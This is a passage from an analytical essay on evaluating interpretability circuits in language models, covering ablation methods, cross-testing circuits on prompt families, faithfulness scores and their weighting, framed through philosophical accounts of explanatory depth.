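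So besides keeping the same network, we need prompts that give a value to the outcome the claim is about, and whether they do depends on how we define that outcome. A sentence about Alice and Bob is not a useful test if Y is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", but it is an ordinary test if Y is the score for the name that occurs once minus the score for the name that occurs twice. Wang and colleagues chose the second definition, so they could use random names.

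Even a large set of relevant prompts can leave out an important change. Suppose every prompt follows the pattern "Mary and John … John gave", with a thousand combinations of names and places. A circuit that copied the first name in the sentence would pass every test, but it would fail on "John and Mary … John gave".

Further training is a borderline case because it changes the weights. A slightly retrained GPT-2 small could count as the same network in a different state or as a new network. If it is a new network, whether the circuit survives is a matter of scope.

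### Ablation and the water on the last day

Hitchcock and Woodward's example of pouring water on a plant on the last day of the season suggests how to think about ablation. They argue that total water is a cause of the plant's height, but is too "coarse-grained" a variable because it hides differences in timing that also matter.

"The other heads are ablated" also covers several different interventions. Mean ablation, as Wang and colleagues used it, keeps the signal that a name comes next. Resampling from a similar sentence keeps that signal but adds details of an irrelevant name, and zero ablation removes everything. A circuit that holds under mean ablation but fails under zero ablation holds for only some of these interventions, like a plant equation that holds only for even watering.

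A circuit claim improves when it states what the ablated heads still contribute, just as the plant equation improves when it uses weekly amounts of water. For example: "Given that the other heads signal that a name comes next, these 26 heads determine which name." Miller and colleagues similarly recommend zero ablation if the circuit is meant to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if the circuit is meant to take that for granted.

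The parallel is inexact because both ways of watering change X, the variable that matters in the equation, whereas ablation changes heads that don't matter much under the circuit claim. A closer parallel would be two ways of making the model treat "Mary" as the repeated name, either by editing the text or by leaving it alone and patching the activations of the heads that detect repetition. Under the claim, the answer should change in the same way in both cases, but the claim might hold for one and fail for the other.

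### How the indirect object circuit scored

Miller and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by rerunning the evaluation of the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges but evaluated it by ablating nodes. A head sends its output to every later component, so when researchers ablate only nodes, the heads in the circuit can still influence each other through connections that the circuit leaves out. Ablating edges cuts those connections.

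The original test had given a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues changed the method one choice at a time:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, but statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ablate every position in the text | Lower |
| Calculate the mean from more prompts | Higher |
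| Use "John and Mary" prompts instead of "Mary and John" prompts | Higher |

A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the connections the researchers cut must, on balance, have favoured the wrong name. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because ablating edges at particular positions is the test that best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. Edge ablation isn't always the easier test to pass; *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found it far harder.

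The scores also varied from prompt to prompt, with an interquartile range of up to 50% and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. The outliers probably come from prompts where the full model barely prefers one name over the other, because the score is then divided by a number close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average, but not on many individual prompts.

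They also draw a stronger conclusion, that the algorithm a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation method. Their evidence comes from a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a short program, so its exact workings are known. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. For "xaxx" it outputs 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.

One connection in this network, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each character. Resample ablation replaces the connection's value with its value on another text. The third character is third in every text, so this changes nothing, and the circuit can leave the connection out. Zero ablation erases the position, so a circuit that must still work under zero ablation has to include the connection.

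An earlier study tested three automatic methods of finding circuits and treated the circuit for zero ablation as the correct answer, although the methods used resample ablation or an approximation to it. All three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods' results with the circuit for resample ablation instead, and had the methods ablate edges, all three found that circuit perfectly.

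Inclusion ranks these two circuits, because the one with the extra connection holds under both kinds of ablation and the one without it holds only under resample ablation. Miller and colleagues nevertheless treat neither as correct until someone specifies whether working out the position is part of the task. Their conclusion seems right if it means that each ablation method tests a different claim. The network itself computes the proportion in the same way whichever method researchers use.

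### Later tests

Later work has confirmed that the replacement value can determine whether a circuit works at all. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour relies on fewer connections. It then evaluates the resulting circuits with replacement values from an altered prompt. Among its circuits for completing docstrings (descriptions attached to Python functions), two scored 0.00 under mean ablation and another scored 0.92. Circuits that survived a change of replacement value generally kept most of the network's connections. This fits the idea that small circuits are more sensitive to the ablation method because testing them disturbs more of the network.

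The ablation method can also affect conclusions about prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether circuits found on one kind of input do better on that kind than circuits found on other inputs. Under resample ablation, they had a small, statistically significant advantage in every model. Under mean ablation the advantage was not significant in any model, and under zero ablation it vanished. Researchers therefore can't assume that a circuit's range of prompts under one kind of ablation holds under the others.

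Some claims depend much less on the ablation method. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks GPT-2 small's heads by how likely they are to be backups, which take over when the main heads are missing. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, the ranking scored between 0.941 and 0.974 whether the researchers used zero, mean or resample ablation or random noise. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753. The co-ablation ranking may be stable partly because a change of method can shift every head's score without changing the heads' order.

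*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines the metric by testing whether circuits make the same mistakes as the full model. A good explanation should reproduce them, since GPT-2 small's errors on prompts that repeat both names are as much a part of its behaviour as its successes. For one automatically discovered indirect object circuit, agreement with the model's errors was only 9.3%. It rose to 37.0% when the search gave half its weight to prompts the model gets wrong. Choosing replacement values to bring the circuit's probabilities as close as possible to the model's didn't guarantee good agreement on errors either.

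Tolerance matters for real circuits as well as for gas laws. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard model with one trained to resist misleading inputs. To reach 85% faithfulness on indirect objects, each needed a circuit of 1,000 edges. To reach 95%, the standard model needed 16,000 edges, while the one trained to resist misleading inputs needed only 2,000. At 70%, the standard model needed fewer edges, but the paper dismisses comparisons below 85% because neither set of edges reproduces the behaviour well enough to be a circuit.

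### A stricter test of irrelevance

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make circuits easier to find by changing how they train the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. The circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

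Their tolerance was a loss of 0.15, which is what a circuit would score if it always gave the right token a probability of 86%. They ablated each node outside the circuit by fixing it at its mean over all the training data. Wang and colleagues also reported mean ablation, but they averaged over similar sentences, which removes less information. An average over all kinds of Python code doesn't even preserve the fact that the model is inside a string.

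Gao and colleagues considered patching between pairs of prompts instead, which made good scores much easier to get in early experiments. They rejected it because it misses parts of the mechanism that stay the same within each pair. In one task, the prompt defines a variable as either a set or a string, and the model later has to continue the variable's name with ".add" or "+=". Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching from one to the other leaves the information about the name unchanged. A circuit could therefore pass the test without the nodes that copy the name to the end of the prompt, although the model needs them to find the right definition.

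They also describe a stricter standard from a method called causal scrubbing, under which replacing an irrelevant node's value with any value it took during training should not harm performance. In their early results, this was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, though their discussion doesn't quantify the difference. Causal scrubbing also requires that values with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable, and their circuits met this condition for only some of the tasks. They say their circuits aren't fully faithful by these standards.

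Gao and colleagues nevertheless defend mean ablation. They argue that unusual activations matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and that in that case such activations should harm performance much more often than help it. They also checked that ablating the circuit itself destroyed the model's performance on the task.

A circuit could pass a test that replaces a node's value with any value from training, yet fail mean ablation, which has been called strictly weaker. Suppose a node's value is always −1 or +1, and later components respond only to its magnitude. Swapping one value for the other changes nothing. But if the two are equally common, their mean is about 0, a value the node never takes, and substituting it could change the answer. If such cases occur, neither test's set of interventions covers the other's.

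### Activations that the network never reaches

This example raises the question of whether an intervention should count when it puts the network into a state that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often produce such states. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and its natural values fill a circle of radius 1. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first number from the first prompt with the second number from the second prompt gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Resample ablation can have the same effect, because each ablated head takes a value it has on some real prompt, but there may be no prompt on which all the heads have those values together.

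Some of these departures are harmless because later parts of the network ignore them. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. In their example, a network with three units sorts inputs into classes A and B. Inputs of class A activate unit 1 or unit 2, inputs of class B activate none, and the network answers A whenever any unit is active. A researcher tries to turn a B into an A by adding the average difference between the classes. For one of the two B inputs, this activates only unit 3, which no natural input activates. The network answers A, as the researcher expected, but by a route it never normally uses.

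Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, including GPT-2 small, and made sure the pathways were inactive on every test prompt. They could then switch the pathways off and see which interventions had depended on them.

Two common measures of how far an activation is from its natural values did worse than chance at identifying these interventions on a task about gendered pronouns, and little better than chance elsewhere. Liu and Chen's method limits later neurons to the values they take in natural runs with the same answer, and checks how much of the model's preference disappears. It worked well when individual neurons went outside their natural range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of their values was unnatural.

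How often this happens without planted pathways seems to depend on the model. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did when Liu and Chen used one search method on subject–verb agreement. Methods that search for effective interventions are especially prone to this. When hidden pathways were available, such a search often found them. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were visible in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of the search's successes relied mainly on them. Gao and colleagues' circuits may have the same problem, because an optimiser chose which nodes to ablate, though Liu and Chen didn't test that procedure.

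A circuit claim is the claim that a model's answer depends on the prompt through particular components. If the model gives the predicted answer under an intervention but reaches it by another route, the claim does not hold there, so the intervention should not count towards the circuit's range.

It is less clear how much a failure in an unnatural state should count against a circuit. That state is outside the circuit's range, since Hitchcock and Woodward don't require an intervention to be likely or even practical. But economists don't hold it against the Phillips curve that brain surgery would disrupt it, and researchers could give little weight to states that the model never reaches by itself. This makes sense if they want to explain how the model completes ordinary sentences, but they should give these states more weight if they want to control the model by changing its activations. Grant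 and colleagues note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

### What an intervention supports

Researchers can test only a small part of a circuit's range, but they often make claims about more of it than they tested. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should match their claims to one of three levels of evidence taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observations show which things occur together, interventions show what changes when we change something, and counterfactual claims describe what would have happened in a particular case.

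One of their examples is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a researcher changes some activations and the model refuses more often, she can conclude that this intervention changes refusal under the conditions she tested, but not that she has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Similarly, if ablating a circuit changes the model's behaviour, this supports a claim about that ablation on the prompts tested. Other circuits might be able to produce the same behaviour.

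Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could interpret about half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not suggest that the findings are unreliable.

They also say that counterfactual claims about a particular prompt are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for many of the what-if questions that matter to depth, because a researcher can rerun the network on the same prompt with a single change and observe the result. But this only answers questions about the changes she tries, and she usually leaves the great majority untried.

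A ranking by inclusion can change when the circuits are tested under more conditions. Suppose that on "Mary and John" prompts, circuit A holds under both mean and resample ablation, while circuit B holds only under mean ablation. A's range seems to contain B's. If someone then tests "John and Mary" prompts under mean ablation and finds that B holds and A fails, neither range contains the other.

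## Testing circuits on each other's prompts, and joining them

Researchers usually test a circuit on the kind of prompts they used to find it. If one team finds circuit A on "Mary and John" prompts and another finds circuit B on "John and Mary" prompts, neither team has evidence about the other's prompts. The two ranges then look incomparable, for one of three possible reasons. Nobody may have tried either circuit on the other's prompts, in which case the ranges might turn out to nest. The teams may have tried and found that each circuit fails on the other's prompts, which is the only case where the ranges are truly incomparable. Or the circuits may explain different behaviours, in which case it makes no sense to rank them.

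### A table of circuits and prompts

To tell these cases apart, researchers can score every circuit on every set of prompts, with the same ablation method, metric and tolerance throughout. The scores below are invented, and a circuit holds if it scores at least 0.85:

| Case | A on A's prompts | A on B's prompts | B on A's prompts | B on B's prompts | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has run the cross-tests | 0.91 | ? | ? | 0.93 | Unknown |
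| Each fails on the other's prompts | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.93 | Incomparable |
| The behaviours differ | 0.91 | No prediction | No prediction | 0.93 | Not rivals |
| A also holds on B's prompts | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.93 | A has the wider range |

Without the two middle columns of scores, all four cases would look the same.

The "no prediction" cells need some care because they can often be filled with a number. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2023) compared the indirect object circuit with a circuit for naming the colour of an object described earlier in the prompt, and found that in GPT-2 medium they share about 78% of their most important attention heads. The indirect object circuit might therefore score quite well on colour prompts. That would show that the network reuses its heads, but a claim about which name the model prefers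 would still predict nothing about colours. A more general claim could be that these heads find the candidates, rule some out and copy the one that is left. Names and colours would then both be values of its outcome, and a low score on either would count as a failure.

The best-known pair of prompt families is still in the first row of the table. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco et al., 2026) traced a separate circuit for every indirect object prompt that the model completed correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean clusters, one for each order of the names, which match the families P1 and P2 used earlier. The wording of the template made no clear difference. This shows that the network's route to the answer depends on the order of the names, but, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes, nobody tested whether a circuit from one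 cluster fails on the other's prompts.

A circuit may also hold on prompts where its discoverers would expect it to fail. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani and colleagues tested the indirect object circuit on variants of the original prompts. Some variants repeat both names, which should confuse heads that discard repeated names. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the network reused every component of the original circuit on the variants and only added input connections. Nainani and colleagues also found that mean ablation can make the circuit look better than the full model, so a good score in one of these cells should be checked with another ablation method.

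### Seventy-five circuits for copying

The fullest table of this kind comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, in which Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether language models use different circuits for common and rare words. In their simple copying task, the model reads five unrelated words, a sixth, ten more, and then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth.

They sorted words by how often they occur in the models' training text and made four bands of prompts. A typical word occurs about 2.4 times per million tokens in the lowest band and about 100 times in the highest. A fifth set of prompts, the control, mixed the bands in proportion to the words' natural frequency. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran an automatic search three times on each set of prompts. The search removes any connection whose resample ablation changes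 the model's output by less than a fixed threshold. They scored each of the resulting 75 circuits on all five sets of prompts.

The circuits looked specialised because those from different bands shared few connections, but circuits from the same band shared only slightly more. In the largest model, the average overlap was 37% between bands and 39% within a band, measured as the share of connections in either circuit that appear in both. The gap was small in every model, but too consistent to be chance.

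The cross-tests gave different results. For the largest model, the table below pools the two lower bands and the two higher ones. The figure for each group on its own prompts is the average of each circuit's score on the exact band it came from.

| Circuits found on | Accuracy on rarer words | Accuracy on commoner words |
|---|---|---|
| Rarer words | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Commoner words | 71.7% | 90.7% |

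Circuits found on rarer words did better in both columns. A generalization with smaller errors everywhere has the wider range at every tolerance, so their range contains that of the circuits found on more common words, at least on these averages. A researcher who had run only the two tests on the circuits' own prompts would have seen 82.9% and 90.7% and could not have ranked the circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size. The circuits found on rarer words keep more connections, about 2,500 compared with 2,100 in this model, and include most of those in the other circuits. Their wider range therefore comes partly from a weaker claim about what the network can do without.

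In the other models above 70 million parameters, the difference between the two directions of transfer was smaller, at 4.7 to 9.1 points. The smallest model copies correctly only 30% to 67% of the time, so its circuits are harder to interpret.

### One core for every band

The researchers sorted the circuits' connections by how many of the five conditions had produced them. The connections found in all five form a universal core. In the largest model, this core kept only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding the rest of one band's circuit raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and by 73.3 points on the other bands, or 97% as much. Across the five models, this proportion ranged from 81% to 97%. It would have been close to zero if the extra connections had helped only on their own band.

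Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added connections as those found in a single condition, but this is hard to reconcile with their other results. The gains match the gap between the core and the full circuit in every model, yet the researchers report elsewhere that connections found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The test probably added everything outside the core. It still shows that the connections a band's circuit has beyond the core help the other bands nearly as much as they help that band.

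A looser core, made of connections found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the gap in the four larger models. This one circuit can replace each model's five and covers all their prompts. The researchers also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the answer followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. They call the mismatch between different-looking circuits and interchangeable behaviour "phantom specialization".

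In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections turned up in all three searches on the same band, yet a circuit from one search did as well on another search's prompts as on its own. Many of the differences between circuits arise because a network often has several routes that would each do the job, and a search that removes connections one at a time has to keep only one. Small differences in the prompts can decide which one remains.

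Bayat Makou and colleagues connect this with earlier work by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who trained very small networks on logical functions and listed every explanation that met the field's usual standards. They found many circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that fitted the same network. The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. If this is also true of language models, two teams that publish different circuits may each have picked one of many equally good circuits. The two circuits would then have the same range, so they would be tied on depth rather than incomparable.

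### Counting components or connections

The result depends on which connections researchers keep when they test a circuit. The copying study used both edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the connections that the search selected, and source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component that sends at least one selected connection. The researchers say that most earlier work on circuits used the coarser source-level test.

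If the search selected only one of a head's 30 outgoing connections, source-level evaluation would leave the other 29 working too, so the circuit's score would include the effects of connections outside it.

In the largest model, the universal core's source-level accuracy was 85 points higher than its edge-level accuracy, which was about 12%. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. A source-level table could therefore make a core appear to hold on every band when it fails on all of them. It could also hide incomparability, because two circuits that use the same heads but connect them differently are identical at source level and must get the same scores in every column.

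### Would the tests have detected a difference?

The circuits transferred between bands either because the network copies rare and common words in the same way, or because the tests were too weak to detect a difference. To check the second possibility, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task that they knew involved two mechanisms. Each prompt starts with one of two cues. Under one cue, the model has to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the last word. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table that it memorised in training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different right answers.

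They trained ten small transformers on a mixture of the two rules, and seven learned both. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged the copying but not the table, while ablating the multilayer perceptrons there did the opposite. They confirmed this before looking for circuits.

The same search and cross-tests then detected the difference in all six models. Circuits found for one rule scored 99.9% on fresh prompts for that rule, but averaged 57.7% on prompts for the other. The test on those prompts is a choice between the two rules' answers, so guessing should score about 50%. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. These circuits belong in the second row of the table because each holds on its own prompts and fails on the other's.

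This control shows that the method can find a large difference that researchers built into a small model, but not that it can find a subtle one in a model trained on ordinary text. For the copying task, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage on a circuit's own band only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. This calculation treats the 15 comparisons for each model as independent, although they come from only three searches per band and share circuits. Circuits had an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own bands, but it depended on the ablation method. The search makes one decision about each connection for the whole text, so if two bands used the same connection at different positions, the circuits would look interchangeable when they weren't.

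How much this matters for a ranking depends on the tolerance. If researchers accept errors of up to ten points, an undetected one-point advantage could change whether a circuit holds on a band only if its score was already within a point of the limit.

The researchers repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits. In a prompt such as "The curtains near the scaffold", the model has to choose "are" over "is" although the nearer noun is singular. Connections found on one band again helped the other bands 94% to 99% as much as their own, and a core shared by most conditions matched the accuracy of the individual circuits. In one of the five models, with 410 million parameters, circuits had a statistically significant advantage of 1.9 points on their own bands. The earlier asymmetry between rarer and more common words reversed in four of the five models, and the circuits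 for rarer words weren't consistently larger, which supports the explanation based on circuit size.

Word frequency is a mild change, however, because copying a rare word doesn't require a different procedure from copying a common one. Changing the order of the names alters where in the sentence the network has to look, so it would be rash to infer that the clusters Franco and colleagues found are also interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that not all structural differences are phantoms. The same head can also carry different signals on different templates, so two circuits with the same parts might compute differently.

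### Failures inside a cell

A circuit can score well in one cell and still fail on some prompts in that column. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which three published circuits did worst. They paired a thousand ordinary task prompts with a thousand prompts that supplied the replacement values, and measured how far each circuit's next-word predictions were from the full model's, with 0 meaning identical.

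For the indirect object circuit, the average distance was 5.15 and the worst was 14.64. Many of the worst prompts involved a romantic object, a kiss or a necklace. For a circuit that completes descriptions of Python functions, the average was 3.91 and the worst was 12.07. In seven of its ten worst cases, the replacement values came from the same function, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" in these cases, although the word did not occur in the prompt it was completing. Some component outside the circuit evidently carried the parameter's name.

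The third circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. It was much more robust, with an average of 2.09 and a worst case of 5.31, and it agreed with the model on the most likely answer even in its ten worst cases. Researchers could also have predicted its worst prompts, which had a late starting year, such as 94, that leaves few correct answers. Their replacement values came from a prompt starting in 01, for which nearly every two-digit ending is correct.

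These tests were harder than the original ones, because the replacement prompts could differ in place and object as well as in names. But the prompts still came from the task's own templates, and a kiss is an ordinary thing to give someone. If a second circuit did well on romantic objects and badly on, say, places, the two circuits would be incomparable within a single column, and a table would show this only if the column were split. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,300 independent samples are enough to set an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the error for 95% of cases. The limit applies only to the kind of prompts sampled, and their data contained only eight different objects.

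### Why joining two accounts is not enough

If the completed cross-tests show that each circuit fails on the other's prompts, we could join the two accounts into one that covers both ranges. Ranking by inclusion would then put the joint account above both originals, because its range contains each of theirs.

But the joint law of falling bodies and gases was no deeper than Galileo's law. Hitchcock and Woodward add that it doesn't explain Galileo's law either. No change to any variable in the joint law would make Galileo's law false, so the joint law doesn't show what Galileo's law depends on.

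Newton's laws do show this. For a short drop near the surface of a planet with mass M and radius R, they imply

h = (GM / 2R²) t²

where G is the gravitational constant. This is Galileo's law, h = at², with its constant a explained. On Earth, a is about 4.9 metres per second squared, and a 44-metre drop takes 3 seconds. On Mars, a is about 1.9 and the same drop takes nearly 5 seconds.

Someone could also cover both planets by joining two versions of Galileo's law, "a is 4.9 on Earth and 1.9 on Mars". This is a better joint law than the one about stones and gases, because it concerns a single outcome and gives the right answer to a question about Mars that Galileo's law for Earth gets wrong. But we can't use it to work out how long the fall would take if the Earth had twice its mass and the same radius. Newton's laws give about 2.1 seconds. They also explain why a differs between Earth and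 Mars, and we can use them to calculate its value on the Moon.

A joint account can do worse than this if its only basis is a record of where each part succeeded. Hitchcock and Woodward's altered version of Galileo's law is an example. With two chosen heights of 5 and 20 metres, it reads

h + (h − 5)(h − 20) = 4.9t²

At 5 and 20 metres the added term is zero, so the law gives the correct times of about 1 and 2 seconds. At 10 metres the left-hand side is −40, which no time of fall can satisfy, and at 21 metres the law gives 2.7 seconds instead of 2.1. If we added factors for every whole number of metres up to a hundred, the law would pass a hundred tests but fail at every height between them. The requirement to hold near the actual values would still rule it out.

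Prompts have no natural distances between them, but we can treat two prompts as neighbours if they differ in one name, place or object. We could join circuits A and B with a list that assigns A to 500 particular prompts and B to another 500. If the list follows no pattern, replacing "store" with "park" could turn a listed prompt into one for which the joint account makes no prediction, so the account resembles the altered law. We could instead join them with a rule, such as using A when the clause begins "Mary and John" and B when it begins "John and Mary". If the rule still works with new names and places, we can use it to answer more what-if questions than either circuit alone, and it should rank above both.

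Another option is to join the two sets of heads into one larger circuit. It might pass on both families, but earlier tests of the indirect object circuit showed that restoring connections can lower a score as well as raise it. Even if the larger circuit passed, it wouldn't explain when the network uses which heads, and it would imply that fewer of the network's components are irrelevant.

### What switches the network

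A rule about the order of the names is better than a list, but it is like the rule about Earth and Mars. We can use it to tell which circuit to expect, but we still don't know what in the network responds to the order. Hitchcock and Woodward hold that a generalization that breaks down when background conditions change has left out a variable that affects the outcome, so the next step is to find that variable. If A and B each fail on the other's prompts, some difference between the two families of prompts must affect how the network reaches its answer, and neither circuit accounts for it.

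In the two-rule models, the input variable is obvious because the cue is a single token. A joint account could therefore begin "under the first cue the answer depends on the prompt through the attention heads, and under the second through the multilayer perceptrons". It would be deeper if researchers also found the activation that represents the cue, and showed that patching it alone makes the network copy a word when the cue calls for the table. Neither circuit predicts the result of this new testing intervention. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't look for such an activation because their aim was to check their method.

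Romantic objects may offer a more natural case. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest, but did not test, that some parts of GPT-2 small outside the indirect object circuit are inactive on most prompts and become active when a romantic object appears. If so, an account that named those parts and what activates them would relate to the original circuit roughly as Newton's laws relate to Galileo's. It would predict that the circuit succeeds when the object is a drink and fails when it is a necklace.

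Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed a systematic way of joining accounts. They retrained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, which it learned to do perfectly, and asked what it had computed by a given layer. One hypothesis is that it has already added the first two numbers. To test this, we can run the network on 2 + 3 + 4 and replace the part of its activation thought to hold the first sum with the corresponding part from a run on 5 + 1 + 7. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 6 + 4 = 10.

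In the early layers, the network kept the three numbers separate, and by the second-to-last layer it had combined them all. In between, none of the informative hypotheses was right for every input, so the researchers let different hypotheses cover different inputs. For each hypothesis, their algorithm finds the largest set of inputs on which that hypothesis reaches a chosen accuracy. It assigns the largest of these sets to its hypothesis, then repeats with the remaining inputs. Inputs that no informative hypothesis can handle go to the trivial hypothesis that the network somehow gets from the numbers to their sum. This is always true but explains nothing about the steps, like choosing the whole network as the circuit. The strength of a joint account is the share of inputs covered by informative hypotheses.

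The researchers also retrained the model to evaluate logical expressions, of which there were only 64. Here too, whether combining hypotheses helped depended on the accuracy required. When the researchers required perfect accuracy, single hypotheses covered at most half of the expressions, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they accepted 80% accuracy, every hypothesis covered all the expressions on its own, so combining them could not increase coverage.

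Pîslar and colleagues illustrate their method with a hypothetical rule for how a network adds three numbers. If the first number, X, is at most 3, the network adds the first two numbers first. If X is between 4 and 6, it adds the last two first, and if X is larger, it adds all three at once. Such a rule would imply that the network switches methods depending on X, which we could test by changing X from 3 to 4. But the algorithm sorts inputs by how well each hypothesis does on them, not by looking for such rules, so the inputs in a group may have nothing else in common.

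The researchers tried all 1,000 sums and all 64 expressions, so their joint accounts can't fail on a new input the way the altered law fails between its chosen heights. But the accounts have a gap because the algorithm scores a hypothesis only on swaps between inputs in the same group. It leaves out swaps between inputs that the network handles differently, which would show what takes the network from one state to the other. A natural next step would be to use half of the inputs to look for a feature that separates the groups, check it on the other half, and then change that feature inside the network.

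There may be no switch between the mechanisms. In the arithmetic task, the accuracy of the partial sums changed gradually from layer to layer, and the researchers conclude that the network doesn't move between stages in sharp steps. If it mixes two mechanisms in proportions that vary with the input, a deeper account would have to give those proportions, much as the plant equation gives the contribution of each litre of water and each gram of fertilizer without naming either as the cause of the plant's growth.

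## Scores that average over prompts and interventions

Researchers usually report one faithfulness score per circuit, rather than a full table of circuits and prompt families, and prefer the circuit with the higher score. Every such score is an average over a set of prompts and interventions, and whoever calculated it chose how much each of them counts. Any two unequal scores can be ordered, even when the circuits' ranges of invariance don't nest, but the order can depend on that choice.

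### The weighting inside a single score

Suppose circuit A scores 0.95 on prompts from family P and 0.60 on prompts from family Q, while circuit B scores 0.75 on P and 0.85 on Q. If a share *w* of the test prompts comes from P, the averages are

A: 0.95*w* + 0.60(1 − *w*) = 0.60 + 0.35*w*

B: 0.75*w* + 0.85(1 − *w*) = 0.85 − 0.10*w*

A scores higher than B only if 0.45*w* is more than 0.25, so P must have more than 5/9 of the weight, or about 56%. A scores higher on a test set with 70% P prompts, by 0.845 to 0.78, but B scores higher on one with equal numbers from each family, by 0.80 to 0.775.

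At a tolerance of 0.15, A holds only on P and B only on Q, so neither range contains the other. If we ranked A and B by the weight of their ranges, A would lead when P had more than half of the weight. Averaging the scores raises that threshold to 5/9 because it gives partial credit for B's 0.75 on P and A's 0.60 on Q, which both count as failures at this tolerance.

Partial credit can also make an average rank a range below a narrower one inside it, which a defensible weighting should never do. Suppose one circuit scores 1.00 on P and 0.80 on Q, and another scores 0.86 on both. At the same tolerance, the second circuit's range contains the first's, but with equal weights the first averages 0.90 and the second 0.86. An average still cannot rank a circuit above another that scores higher on every family.

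The interventions have weights too. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation throughout when they reported that the indirect object circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This amounts to giving mean ablation all the weight and resample and zero ablation none.

The usual formula for faithfulness also weights prompts unequally, because it divides the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's average instead of averaging the ratios for each prompt. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, the circuit's is 4 and 0.5, and the ablated model has no preference. Dividing the averages gives 90%, while averaging the ratios gives 75%. The formula gives the first prompt four fifths of the weight because the full model is more confident about it. Averaging the ratios weights both prompts equally, but Miller and colleagues found that it can produce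 absurd values when the full model barely prefers either name.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers state the weighting first and then work out how precisely their tests estimate the resulting average. He writes the quantity to be estimated as

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where X is a prompt drawn from a stated prompt distribution, I is an intervention drawn from a stated intervention distribution, Y is a score between 0 and 1, and E is the average over both distributions. For circuits, Y can be the share of the original behaviour that patching restores:

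Y = (g_patched − g_altered) / (g_original − g_altered)

Here g is the logit difference, measured on the original prompt, on an altered prompt, and on the altered prompt with the circuit's activations copied from the original. Asiaee sets scores above 1 to 1 and scores below 0 to 0, because his simplest guarantees require a bounded score. This removes extreme outliers, but it also gives a circuit that overshoots the full model the same score as one that matches it exactly.

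If a researcher fixes the number of tests *n* in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives the average a margin of error of √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)), where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. Being 95% sure of the average to within 0.05 takes 738 tests. But the guarantee fails if she checks the results after 100, 500 and 1,000 tests and stops when they look good, because each check is another chance to be misled.

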